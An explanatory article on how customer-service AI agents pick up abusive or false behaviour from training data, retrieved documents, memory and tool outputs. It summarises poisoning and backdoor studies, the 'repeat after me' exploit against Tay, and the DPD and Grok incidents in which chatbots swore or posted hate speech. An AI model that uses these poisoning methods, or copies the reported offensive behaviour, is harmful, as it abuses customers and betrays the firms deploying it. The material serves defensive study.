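# How customer-service AI agents pick up bad language and bad data from outside sources

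## How outside data reaches a customer-service agent

A customer-service AI agent is software that answers a company's customers by chat, email or phone. It uses a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting which words are likely to come next. The company connects the model to its help articles, order system and other services. Because products and return policies change often, the company has to keep supplying the agent with new material. Much of that material comes from sources the company doesn't control, including customers, social media users, and other firms' websites and chatbots.

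Some of this material is abusive or wrong, and occasionally someone has tampered with it. An agent that takes it in can start insulting customers or giving them bad advice. The best-known case is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post abuse within a day of its launch in 2016. This problem is called *contamination*, which means any change for the worse in an agent's language or decisions, lasting or temporary, that comes from outside material it took in. Contamination often follows an *update*, which is any change to a deployed agent, whether new training, documents, instructions or code.

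### One sentence in a weekly update

An online kitchen-appliance retailer might update its support agent every Monday with 100,000 records of past conversations, the product knowledge base, social-media posts about the firm, and logs from its delivery partner's chatbot. One week's batch might include the sentence "Only an idiot needs help descaling a kettle."

How much harm the sentence does depends mostly on where it ends up. It can change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds to text. Or it can enter the *context*, the text the model has when it writes a reply: instructions, the conversation so far, retrieved documents and tool results. Material gets into the context from a document store, from the agent's own notes on earlier sessions, or live from a tool or another agent. Counting changes to the weights, there are four routes, and the retailer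 has to clean up differently after each.

### Into the weights, by fine-tuning

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. For each recorded exchange, the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to the recorded reply, given the customer's message. When a firm periodically fine-tunes its chatbot on the chatbot's recent conversations, the practice is called *dialog-based learning*.

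If the kettle sentence is the reply, perhaps because the partner's chatbot produced it or an impatient employee wrote it, training makes the model more likely to write it. If a customer typed it, the effect depends on whether the firm trains the model to predict customers' messages as well as replies. One such sentence in 100,000 records will probably change the model's weights very little, but several thousand could change them much more.

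Once training on a bad record has changed the model's weights, deleting the record from the retailer's archive doesn't change the model. The retailer has to go back to a copy of the model from before the bad batch. If it wants to keep the rest of the update, it has to retrain that copy without the bad examples.

Retraining a customer-service model does not necessarily remove the effects of bad data. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Airbnb in which the company periodically retrained its customer-support models. Continuing from the previous checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) with a mix of old and new data gave better results than training on new data alone. Precision among the top eight retrieved documents rose by 8% on historical data and 4% on recent data. This is a sensible way to keep a model from forgetting, but each round starts from the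 previous round's weights, and the old data can reintroduce bad examples.

### Into the context, by retrieval

*Retrieval* adds text to the model's context without changing its weights. When a customer asks about descaling, search software finds the passages in the company's documents that best match the question and places them in the context. Suppose an automatic tool has turned last week's conversations into help articles, and one article includes the kettle sentence. The model may now repeat that sentence to anyone whose question brings up the article, though a customer asking about toasters will most likely never see it.

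The remedy is to delete the document or disconnect its source, although a copy can remain after the original is gone. *Importing knowledge sources for an advanced AI agent*, from the help-desk software company Zendesk, explains that its agents search the current version of a connected help center. For external sources, such as pages collected by a web crawler, they search the content from the last sync, which usually happens every 24 hours. If the retailer corrects a web page at noon on Monday, the agent may still use the old version in its answers on Tuesday morning. Intercom, which sells a support agent named Fin, promises in Fin's *Knowledge Sources* (2023) that when a source is removed, answers reflect the change instantly.

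Another Intercom feature, which the company is phasing out, carries a less obvious risk. According to Sher, in *Use content from conversations [beta]*, the feature reads up to 20,000 staff conversations from the previous month and writes short snippets for Fin to draw on. A firm can switch it off at any time, but this only stops new snippets and leaves the old ones in the knowledge base. A retailer that found abuse there would still have to delete those snippets itself after switching the feature off.

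### Into memory

*Memory* is the notes that an agent stores in one session and reads in later ones. Salesforce's *Agentic Memory* describes a typical design. During a conversation, the system periodically extracts a summary of what happened, facts about the customer and the customer's preferences. Summaries and facts stay until somebody deletes them. Preferences fade unless later conversations reinforce them. Each preference has a confidence score between 0 and 1, capped at 0.75 for those the system inferred and the customer never stated.

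Salesforce ties these notes to one individual, so if the kettle sentence came up in one man's chat, it can affect only his later chats. This depends on the software keeping customers' notes apart. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) discusses MemLeak, a study with synthetic users that traced leaks between customers to a shared store returning one user's entries to another. Partitioning the store, filtering by owner, or checking who owns each retrieved entry could each block the leak. *PerMIT* (2026), a paper on securing agents' memory, cites work in which shared notes caused contamination between users without an attacker.

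Clearing the memory removes the effect if the retailer can find the bad notes, which may be hard. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) simulated pairs of online discussions among AI agents. The two discussions in each pair differed only in whether the first agent to respond was hostile or constructive. All the later agents had the same neutral instructions. In one setup, they saw a running summary of the discussion and the message they were answering, but not the full transcript. A toxicity classifier, a model that scores text for insults, threats, hate or other abuse, rated each summary and reply from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for flagging.

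Summaries of the hostile discussions tended to pass. They contained sentences like "the discussion has become heated, with participants expressing strong disagreement", which no filter would stop. Yet the replies that followed were more toxic than in the matched constructive runs. Wang and colleagues measure this as the sub-threshold propagation gap:

SPG(τ) = E[tox(next reply) | tox(memory) < τ, hostile run] − E[tox(next reply) | tox(memory) < τ, constructive run]

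Both terms are average toxicity scores that count only the cases in which the memory looked clean. A gap above zero means that clean-looking notes went together with more toxic replies. Cleaning the hostile text before the system summarized it shrank the gap substantially, while cleaning only the finished summary could leave the influence in place. The experiment used 200 pairs of discussion threads, not support chats, and ran mainly on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The later agents also saw the message they were answering, so the summary may not account for the whole gap. Still, scanning a retailer's memory store and finding no rude words doesn't prove that the store is harmless. Deleting everything the agent noted from the affected sessions onward is a safer fix, though a cruder one.

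### Through a tool or another agent

A customer asks where her parcel is. The retailer's agent asks the delivery partner's chatbot, and the reply, including the sentence about the kettle, enters the agent's context. A search of the retailer's own documents and weights would find nothing wrong. Security people would call the partner's chatbot a *compromised system*, meaning a chatbot, tool or data service whose output an attacker or a fault has corrupted.

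*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats bad outside content as a risk in every tool an agent can use, because tools return their content directly into the model's context. On its own, a bad sentence stays in the context only until that conversation ends, and disconnecting the source protects every conversation that starts afterwards.

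The path gets longer when data passes from one route to another. The agent may save the partner's answer to its memory, and the brief warns that an agent can then act on a false premise long after the source is gone. The conversation may also go into the archive and become one of next Monday's 100,000 records. By then, cutting off the partner no longer removes its answer.

### Neighbouring problems that get the same name

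*Poisoning* is deliberate contamination. If an irritated customer types the kettle sentence and it ends up in the training data, the data is contaminated but not poisoned. It is poisoning if a competitor types the sentence into five hundred chats, hoping that the retailer trains on its logs. The resulting model might behave the same way in both cases, but the difference matters for defence because a competitor can reword a sentence that a filter blocks and try again.

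*Prompt injection* is text in outside material that a model wrongly treats as an instruction, such as a product review containing the line "tell every customer to buy elsewhere". The kettle sentence gives no instruction. It can do harm simply because the model has to read it. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, draw this line with some care. They separate an agent that mistakes data for a command from an agent whose judgment the data has merely swayed, and they write the condition for sound judgment as

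J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

Here *q* is the user's request, *d* the data the agent must read, *J* the decision it reaches, and δ an addition that has no bearing on the right answer. If somebody pads a set of kettle reviews with empty praise, the agent should still rank the kettles the same way. Qu and colleagues compared existing defences and found that CaMeL, a design that derives the agent's actions from the user's request alone, fully stops outside text from acting as a command but does nothing to guarantee that *J* stays the same when δ is added to *d*. A retailer's agent could therefore be well protected against prompt injection and still pick up insults from the text it reads.

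A customer can also get an agent to swear, for example by asking for a rude poem about the firm. If the customer does this by overriding the agent's instructions, the Frontier Model Forum would class it as direct prompt injection. A screenshot of the poem may embarrass the firm, but the customer asked for the poem, and it affects no other conversation. The poem becomes a source of contamination only if the transcript later returns to the agent through its memory or an update.

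*Benchmark contamination* means that test questions have leaked into a model's training data, so its test scores overstate its ability. It has little in common with the problems described here except the word "contamination".

### What vendors do in 2026

Fine-tuning leaves the most persistent traces, but judging by vendors' documentation, most customer-service agents are kept current through retrieval and changed instructions instead. Salesforce has firms build libraries of files, help articles and crawled web pages for its agents to search. Zendesk's knowledge sources work similarly.

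Past conversations do reach these agents, but generally as documents. Zendesk offers a tool that analyzes solved tickets and drafts up to 40 help articles, which staff can review and edit before publishing. Vendors also advertise "self-improving" agents. According to CX Foundation (2026), a customer-service trade outlet, the term typically means that a second AI agent watches how human staff solve new problems and writes new knowledge content for the agent that talks to customers. Zendesk says its Resolution Learning Loop learns from every conversation "without the need for manual retraining". The company plans to use technology from Forethought, which it bought in March 2026, to have the loop generate new procedures and test them before deployment, which would change the agent's instructions.

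Zendesk's marketing describes its platform as trained on roughly 20 billion ticket interactions, but its documentation is more specific. Zendesk says that its own models output labels and never free text, and that OpenAI, which supplies some of its generative features, does not train on what customers enter in those features. Abusive tickets could conceivably teach a labelling model to sort messages badly, but not to swear, because it doesn't write text.

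Memory is common but not universal. Salesforce has it, and so do the agent vendors Decagon and Sierra. *User memory* (Jiang, 2026) describes Decagon's, and Sierra claims in *Agent Data Platform* that every conversation enriches its own. In May, Zendesk's agents did not yet keep memory natively between interactions, according to The Letter Two's *Twilio Takes On ‘Agent Amnesia’ So Customers Never Have to Repeat Themselves* (2026).

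Intercom is the clear exception on fine-tuning. Doyle, in *AI model training and fine-tuning*, states that the company trains its own models on logs of real conversations between Fin and customers. It excludes conversations that human staff handled, and it first removes names and other identifiers. This protects privacy but would not remove the kettle sentence, which identifies nobody. The training data also typically include the articles that Fin retrieved while answering, so the content of a bad document in the knowledge base can end up in the model's weights. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex*, from March 2026, reported that nearly all of Fin's English-language chat and email ran on the company's own model, when Fin was resolving almost two million issues a week. The company also claimed to be the only vendor in its field with a custom model of this quality, a claim about competitors that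 deserves some caution.

If a firm that uses Fin opts out, Intercom stops making new training data from its conversations. But the firm cannot choose which model answers its customers, so its agent could still run on a model trained on conversations with other firms' customers.

The Airbnb pilot is a milder case of learning from live work, because a human support agent saw every suggested reply before it could reach a customer. The models suggested two replies, and the agent chose between them and marked what was missing. Forty agents annotated more than 5,000 cases, and a round of retraining came to take weeks instead of three months.

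### Provenance and validation

Two kinds of protection apply to all four routes. One is *data provenance*, the record of where a piece of data came from, who changed it and under what permission the firm uses it. For example, the record might show that the kettle sentence arrived in the delivery partner's log on a certain date and that a summarizing tool then copied it into a help article. The retailer can use this record to trace the article, the training batch and any notes that contain the sentence. Intercom offers a very basic version that lets staff filter the knowledge base for content "Created by Fin".

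*Input validation* means checks that data must pass before an agent learns from it or reads it. The retailer might run a toxicity classifier over the 100,000 records, or have an employee approve each new article. At Airbnb, Zhao and colleagues used a filter based on a language model, not to catch insults but to remove training examples whose annotations ignored the prompt or conflicted with what the support agent had told the customer. The filter removed 14.3% of the examples for the search and ranking models and 34.5% of those for the model that writes replies. The share of relevant documents that the search found rose from 67.0% to 70.8%, while the helpfulness of the replies did not change significantly.

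## Tay, and the experiment that measured how chatbots learn abuse

Tay is the usual example of a chatbot that learned abuse from its users, but Microsoft didn't explain in its apology how much of the abuse Tay had learned and how much it was only repeating.

Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search unit launched the chatbot Tay on 23 March 2016, as Vanian reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016). Its designers wanted it to sound like a good-natured young American woman, and anyone on Twitter could talk to it. It soon began posting racist and sexist slurs, and Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours. Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, the company's head of research, said in Microsoft's statement *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that the company was deeply sorry.

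### What Tay repeated and what it may have learned

Some of the abuse required no learning. According to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016), a student newspaper, users found that if they tweeted "repeat after me" at Tay, it would repost the message that came with the request. A bot that does this is copying text from its context. The request is much like a customer asking a support agent for a rude poem, except that Tay's posts were public, so anyone on Twitter could read what one user had asked for.

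Other evidence suggests that Tay did more than copy. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported that the account began by parroting users and ended up generating offensive posts of its own. According to Tay's website, quoted in International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". That could mean several things. Microsoft might have been fine-tuning Tay on its conversations or storing notes about each user. Tay might also have picked up the tone of whatever conversation it was in, in which case an offensive reply to an offensive tweet would not be evidence that its weights had changed.

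Lee wrote that Microsoft had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack", but he didn't explain how users' messages had changed what Tay posted later. A Microsoft spokesperson told eWeek that some users had coordinated to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", which adds little. Researchers have sometimes said that Tay used dialog-based learning, citing Lee's statement, but he doesn't say that.

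The repair depends on how Tay came to produce abuse. Removing one function would have stopped Tay from repeating messages but would not have undone any change to its weights.

### The learning loop

Testing whether users can teach a chatbot abuse requires running the whole cycle of conversation and retraining, then measuring the chatbot's replies. Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) did this in a laboratory at Virginia Tech for *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes theirs as the first study of abuse deliberately planted in a deployed chatbot.

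In dialog-based learning, a program splits the chatbot's recent conversations into training pairs. Each pair consists of a user's message and the turns just before it (three in this experiment). A new version of the chatbot, fine-tuned on these pairs, then goes online, and its conversations become the training material for the next round.

The training program uses the chatbot's own messages in these pairs only as context, because imitating them would reinforce the chatbot's mistakes. The chatbot therefore learns to talk like the people who talk to it. If a customer types "Only an idiot needs help descaling a kettle", the training program treats that as an example of how to answer.

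Each training pair consists of a context *c* and a reply *r*. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise this sum:

L(M, c, r) = Σₜ log M(rₜ | c, r₁ … rₜ₋₁)

*M* is the model, and *rₜ* is the *t*-th token in the reply, where a token is a word or part of a word. M(rₜ | c, r₁ … rₜ₋₁) is the probability the model assigns to that token, given the context *c* and the earlier tokens in the reply. The sum runs over all the tokens in the reply.

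Suppose each of the eight words in the kettle sentence is one token, and the untrained model gives each a probability of 1 in 100. The sum is 8 × log 0.01, or about −36.8. If training raises each probability to one half, the sum rises to about −5.5 and the model becomes far more likely to write the sentence. The formula is the same whether or not the sentence is rude.

The formula does depend on *c*. Training makes a reply more likely after the context it appeared in and, to some extent, after similar contexts. A chatbot can therefore learn to be rude in one kind of conversation and stay polite in another.

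### Two chatbots and a crowd of simulated users

Weeks and colleagues used two chatbots. They built the first, DD-BART, by fine-tuning BART, a 140-million-parameter language model, on about 13,000 everyday conversations from websites for learners of English. The second was a 400-million-parameter version of BlenderBot, which Facebook had trained on carefully chosen dialogues that show empathy, knowledge and personality. BlenderBot's developers claimed that this kind of training also keeps toxicity down.

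The users were chatbots too. A larger BlenderBot, with a billion parameters, acted as the user for DD-BART, and BlenderBot talked to another copy of itself. Hiring people for conversations on this scale would have been very expensive, and asking them to talk with a chatbot being taught to insult them would have raised ethical problems. For each chatbot, the researchers generated 24,000 conversation threads of ten turns, which gave 120,000 training pairs. They trained on a random half of the pairs, repeated this five times with different halves, and averaged the results.

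The attacker was software that posed as an ordinary user and controlled only its own side of some conversations. It had no access to the training process and couldn't change the chatbot's replies or what other users wrote. Weeks and colleagues varied the share of conversations it took part in from 1% to 40%, and it wrote something abusive at every turn. They tried abuse picked at random from a collection of tweets and abuse that another language model wrote to fit the conversation.

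After retraining, the researchers sent each chatbot 1,000 clean messages and 1,000 abusive ones and calculated its *response toxicity rate*, the percentage of test messages that it answered abusively. The clean messages came from a collection of friendly small talk, and the abusive ones from Reddit threads in which one toxic comment had followed another. The researchers used a toxicity classifier trained on Wikipedia comments to identify abusive replies.

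The researchers tuned this classifier for precision, the share of flagged items that are abusive, and reached 95.8%. This lowered its recall to 65.9%, meaning it missed about a third of the abuse in its own test. The rates that follow are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

### Polite customers saw almost nothing

Both chatbots almost never gave toxic responses when their training data contained no abuse. The table shows their response toxicity rates after training on different amounts of abuse. These rates are for the version of the attack in which a chatbot built to be abusive wrote the insults.

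| Threads containing abuse | DD-BART, clean messages | DD-BART, abusive messages | BlenderBot, clean messages | BlenderBot, abusive messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00% | 0.64% | 0.04% | 0.58% |
| 1% | 0.12% | 9.58% | 0.20% | 4.64% |
| 10% | 3.42% | 37.80% | 2.66% | 24.38% |
| 30% | 21.98% | 60.52% | 7.60% | 40.06% |
| 40% | 35.40% | 66.54% | 8.70% | 42.88% |

At 30%, DD-BART insulted more than one in five people who had said nothing rude. If the classifier missed as much abuse here as in its own test, the true figure would be nearer one in three. But a support desk would probably notice abuse in 30% of its conversations, so the 1% row is more useful.

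One percent of the threads was 240 conversations out of 24,000. Across all versions of the attack, the chatbots gave abusive replies to at most 0.20% of clean messages. The highest rate on abusive messages was 13.78%, from DD-BART after training on the random tweets, up from 0.64% before the attack.

Suppose the retailer tests its updated agent with 100 polite questions. If the agent behaves like BlenderBot in the 1% row, and each reply is independent of the others, there is about an 82% chance that all 100 replies will be clean. The team would then approve the update. With 100 abusive messages instead, the chance of seeing no abusive reply falls below 1%. The model has the same fault in both tests, but polite questions rarely trigger it. Customers will trigger it, because people who write to a support desk are often angry, and some of them swear.

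Two things probably explain the gap. First, both chatbots had learned from mostly polite conversation before the attack, so they strongly tended to answer polite messages politely, and it took a lot of abuse to change that. Second, the attacker insulted the chatbot turn after turn. When it sent its second insult in a thread, the context usually still included the first, so many of the training pairs showed abuse following abuse. The simulated users, who were polite to begin with, gave the model very few examples of a calm answer to an insult.

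Abuse written to fit the conversation had a much larger effect than random tweets. With 30% of threads affected, it brought DD-BART's rate on clean messages to 21.98%, compared with 1.52% for the tweets. Weeks and colleagues think a fitting insult is easier to learn because it has some connection to what came before. If they are right, training on real support logs is risky, since a furious customer is normally replying to something the agent has just said.

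BlenderBot held up better on clean messages. The researchers suspect that its empathetic training data protected it, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because BlenderBot was also almost three times the size of DD-BART, talked to different simulated users, and was retrained with different settings. BlenderBot did worse than DD-BART when the attacker prompted an existing language model to write insults for 30% of the threads. It answered 43.22% of abusive messages with abuse, compared with 31.34% for DD-BART.

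### Filtering the training data

As an obvious countermeasure, Weeks and colleagues ran their toxicity classifier over the training pairs, removed what it flagged, and trained the chatbots on the rest. With abuse in 30% of threads, DD-BART's response toxicity rate fell from 21.98% to 0.00% on clean messages and from 60.52% to 5.86% on abusive ones. BlenderBot's rate fell from 7.60% to 0.00% on clean messages and from 40.06% to 2.22% on abusive ones.

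The filter caught 96.67% of the abuse that the attacker had planted in DD-BART's conversations and let through about one item in thirty. That reduced the 30% attack to something close to the 1% attack. The results resemble the table's row for the 1% attack, with no visible effect on clean messages but a remaining problem on abusive ones. A retailer that filters its data therefore still has to test the new model with rude messages.

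The result also overstates how well the filter works, because the same classifier helped to choose the attacker's insults, removed them from the training data, and scored the chatbot's replies. Abuse that it couldn't recognize would have gone undetected at every stage. When the researchers used a classifier trained only on the category "insult", recall on DD-BART's data dropped from 96.67% to 70.05%. Perspective API, a moderation service from Google, caught only 17.3% of the abuse at its recommended threshold of 0.9. At 0.5 it did much better, but DD-BART still gave abusive replies to 10.86% of abusive messages.

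Screening the chatbot's replies as well as its training data slightly reduced how often BlenderBot answered abusive messages with abuse, to 1.02%, but barely reduced the rate for DD-BART, to 5.42%. The training filter was considerably less effective against reworded abuse. With the filter, DD-BART gave abusive replies to 8.00% of clean messages and 36.72% of abusive ones, compared with 18.74% and 56.80% without it.

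Weeks and colleagues also studied a variant in which the chatbot becomes abusive only when a certain word or phrase appears in the conversation. Security researchers call this a *backdoor*. It is harder to notice than general rudeness because the chatbot behaves normally with anyone who doesn't use the phrase, and the usual automatic scores for coherence and grammar showed no significant decline. But it was easier to filter out, because the model needs many training examples that pair the phrase with abuse, and a filter that removes most of them keeps it from learning the connection.

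### What the simulation leaves out

Both models were small and old even in 2023. Weeks and colleagues didn't have the access they needed to retrain ChatGPT or GPT-3, and larger public models cost too much to train. The simulated users are a more serious limitation, because real customers make typing errors, change the subject and swear for reasons of their own. The researchers say they don't know how the artificial conversations affected the attack.

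They also left out any checks on accounts. A real company might notice that a few hundred new accounts do nothing but insult its chatbot, and block them before the next update. This would make an attack harder, but it wouldn't do much about contamination without an attacker, where thousands of genuine customers each send one or two abusive messages.

Finally, the experiment measured only one round of retraining. If the chatbot insults a customer, the customer may well insult it back, and that reply would become a training example for the next round. One round isn't enough to tell whether the abuse would build up or fade as polite conversations outnumber it.

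### A larger model with safety training

Some of the same researchers later tested a model closer to those that companies use. In *Optimus*, Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-Chat, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. The version they used has 7 billion parameters, fifty times as many as DD-BART. It dates from 2023 and is now old, but it uses the same kind of technology as today's support agents.

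Of the 40,000 training examples, 12,000 (30%) were abusive. The 30% in the earlier experiment was a share of threads rather than of individual examples. The abuse came largely from people, in Reddit comments and in conversations where paid volunteers had tried to provoke chatbots. After fine-tuning, LLaMA-2-Chat's response toxicity rate on abusive messages rose from 8.8% to 50.8%, despite Meta's safety training.

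The rate stayed at about zero on clean messages, compared with 21.98% for DD-BART, but the design of the experiment may partly explain this low rate. The clean test messages came from the same collection of small talk as the polite training examples, while the abusive examples came from other collections with other topics. The model could have learned to answer small talk politely and to allow abusive answers to everything else. In the earlier experiment, the attacker interrupted the small-talk conversations themselves.

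Filtering also worked less well than it had for DD-BART. Removing the examples flagged by the best of three classifiers lowered the rate on abusive messages to 28.2%, still three times the starting level. Even a filter that catches nine out of ten abusive examples leaves 1,200 of the 12,000 in place.

Cheruvu and colleagues got a far better result when they kept the flagged examples but replaced each abusive reply with a stock polite sentence. The rate dropped to 0.9%, well below where it had started. Like deletion, replacement removes a bad example, but it also gives the model a good example of how to respond to abuse, which it would otherwise rarely see.

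The team also tested less obvious kinds of harm: agreeing with a hateful remark, voicing a stereotype, or missing signs that a user is in distress. When such replies made up only 10% of the training examples, LLaMA-2-Chat's rate of giving them rose from 13.1% to 59.6%, and the best filter reduced it only to 44.1%. These replies need not contain a rude word, so a classifier that looks for insults could easily miss a support agent cheerfully agreeing with a customer's racist remark about a delivery driver.

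### The number of bad examples or their share

The experiment with DD-BART can't show whether a few hundred bad records do less harm in a firm's archive of 100,000, where they make up a fraction of one percent, than in a smaller archive. It always used 24,000 threads, so the number of abusive messages rose whenever their share did.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input.

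The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents, and their share of the training text made almost no difference. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked on models of every size, although the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the 600-million-parameter model.

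These models learned the backdoor during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. A company that customizes a support agent normally does so later, through fine-tuning, so the team repeated the test at that stage. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger phrase. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make the switch happen more than 80% of the time, whether the training set contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. A separate test, in which the phrase made Meta's Llama 3.1 comply with harmful requests, showed the same pattern.

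For the retailer, 90 records would be 0.09% of one Monday's batch. This doesn't show that 90 rude customers could turn its agent abusive, because Souly and colleagues didn't test abuse, and a backdoor is unusually easy to teach. Ordinary training text never contains the trigger phrase, so no amount of it can teach the model a different response to it. Polite replies to ordinary questions do counteract general rudeness, so the share of bad examples probably matters there. The clean-message columns for DD-BART and BlenderBot fit this, with almost nothing at 1% and a steep rise after 10%.

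Abusive messages may lie somewhere in between. If the training data contain few calm replies to insults, an insult from a customer works a little like a trigger phrase, and a small number of bad examples can have a large effect. This would explain why 1% of threads was enough to produce a response toxicity rate of up to 13.78%, and why the stock polite sentence worked so well for LLaMA-2-Chat. None of these studies tested the idea directly, so it remains a guess.

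In its own account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Further training weakened the planted behaviour. When the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the clean ones that followed eventually brought the attack's success rate close to zero. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 examples of the correct behaviour were enough to reduce the rate sharply. A retailer's later updates might therefore repair some of the damage from a bad one, if they don't contain more abuse of the same kind.

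The danger is probably smaller for a firm that trains its agent only on what human staff wrote. Its log contains many calm replies to angry people, which is roughly the kind of data Cheruvu and colleagues had to create. A customer's insult then becomes useful context, as long as the reply to it was decent.

Customers can still influence a model when their words are left out of the replies, because some developers also train models on users' ratings. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that a single user with only prompts and up or down votes could plant false facts in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on such feedback.

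## Two chatbots that turned offensive after an update

An update can change a chatbot's language overnight, even without new training. The parcel firm DPD and Elon Musk's AI company xAI each blamed an update when its chatbot turned offensive. DPD never said publicly what it had changed. xAI gave a detailed account, but outsiders can check only part of it.

### DPD's chatbot swore on request

In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, asked DPD's support chatbot about a missing parcel. The bot couldn't find the parcel, connect him to an employee or give him the call centre's number. According to IBTimes UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears*, he then tried to find out what it could do, asking for a joke and later for a poem about a chatbot that can't do anything. He hadn't named the firm, but the bot wrote about "a chatbot named DPD".

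The BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer* reported that Beauchamp also asked the bot to recommend better delivery firms and to "exaggerate and be over the top in your hatred", and it answered that DPD was the worst delivery firm in the world. Quiroz-Gutierrez's (2024) *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* reported that the bot wrote that its rules forbade swearing, but swore anyway when Beauchamp asked. He complained that it "swore at me", though the reply was a cheerful expletive followed by a promise to be as helpful as possible.

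His post drew 800,000 views in a day. DPD told reporters that it had run an AI element in its chat successfully for years and that "an error occurred after a system update yesterday". It said it had switched the AI element off immediately. The chatbot seemed to be back online by the following Monday.

The only outside material known to have affected the bot's language was the customer's own request, so none of this shows contamination. A language model will often write in whatever style a user requests unless its training, the company's instructions or a filter prevents it. DPD's update may have weakened one of those restraints, for example by switching to another model, rewording the instructions, removing a filter on outgoing replies or breaking the code that connects these parts. It's also possible that the old version would have sworn just as readily if someone had asked.

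The bot's remark about its rules is weak evidence that its instructions still banned swearing. If they did, the update hadn't deleted the ban, and the fault lay elsewhere. But a model can also invent such a rule, because chatbots so often refuse to swear.

In *A customer managed to get the DPD AI chatbot to swear*, Collins attributes the swearing to training data, since developers find it hard to remove all the profanity from such large collections of text. Nearly every large language model has this problem, so it doesn't explain why this bot misbehaved after this update. A retailer following this reasoning might spend a week deleting rude conversations from its archive when the fault was a missing filter. DPD would have had better reason to suspect its data if the bot had sworn at customers who asked politely about their parcels.

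### Grok's sixteen hours

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies publicly on the social network X, which Musk also owns, when people tag its account in a thread. On 4 July 2025, Musk announced that the company had improved Grok "significantly". Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI changed its published instructions for Grok that same weekend. The new instructions were to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

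xAI dates the decisive change to about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company said that it had updated "an upstream code path", meaning code that does its work before the model writes a reply. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made insinuations about people with Jewish surnames. Members of Congress later wrote that it had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

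The update was live for 16 hours, so it would have ended at about 3 p.m. Pacific time. That roughly fits NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), which reported that Grok appeared to stop giving text answers that afternoon. Grok kept posting images for a while, then stopped that too. Three days later, xAI published a more detailed explanation than Microsoft had given about Tay.

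According to xAI, the update had brought back "deprecated" instructions, old lines that its developers had retired but not deleted. These made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. To find the lines responsible, xAI ran *ablations*, experiments that remove part of a system to see what changes. It blamed three instructions:

- Grok should speak bluntly and not worry about offending "people who are politically correct".
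- It should work out a post's tone, context and language, and match them in its answer.
- It should reply "just like a human" and hold the reader's interest, without repeating what the post already said.

xAI said that it had removed the old code and restructured the system, and it published the new instructions.

### From a hostile thread to a hostile reply

When somebody tags Grok, its context contains xAI's instructions and posts from the thread. The probability that it writes a particular reply is

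M(r | i, t)

where *M* is the model with its weights, *r* the reply, *i* the instructions and *t* the posts in the thread. Fine-tuning changes *M*. If xAI's account is right, only *i* changed on 7 July.

Suppose *t* is full of insults. A model instructed to answer neutrally will probably discuss the insults without adding any, but one instructed to reflect the tone of the post will treat them as an example of how its reply should sound. The line about not being afraid to offend then removes a reason to avoid them. In a thread about baseball, the same instructions may produce only a chatty answer, so someone who tested them only on friendly posts could easily have missed the problem.

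Grok's replies also become part of the thread, so if someone tags it again, the context may contain another hostile post, from Grok's own account. xAI reported a similar effect, saying that the instructions made Grok reinforce leanings that users had already triggered, including hate speech in the same thread.

This contamination comes only from the context, so it lasts only as long as the hostile posts stay there. A retailer could cause the same problem with a harmless-looking instruction such as "match the customer's tone". Most customers would get friendly answers, but one who types "Only an idiot needs help descaling a kettle" might get a similarly rude reply.

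Other evidence suggests that Grok does copy tone. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik et al., 2026) collected more than a million posts from threads involving Grok between March and October 2025. An automatic classifier flagged 366 of Grok's replies (0.09%) as toxic, and three annotators read them all. These replies fell mainly into two groups. In some, a user had asked Grok to play a character, and in others, Grok had matched a user's aggressive or profane language. For example, when one person swore at Grok over a question about boiling water, it gave a scientific explanation with plenty of swearing.

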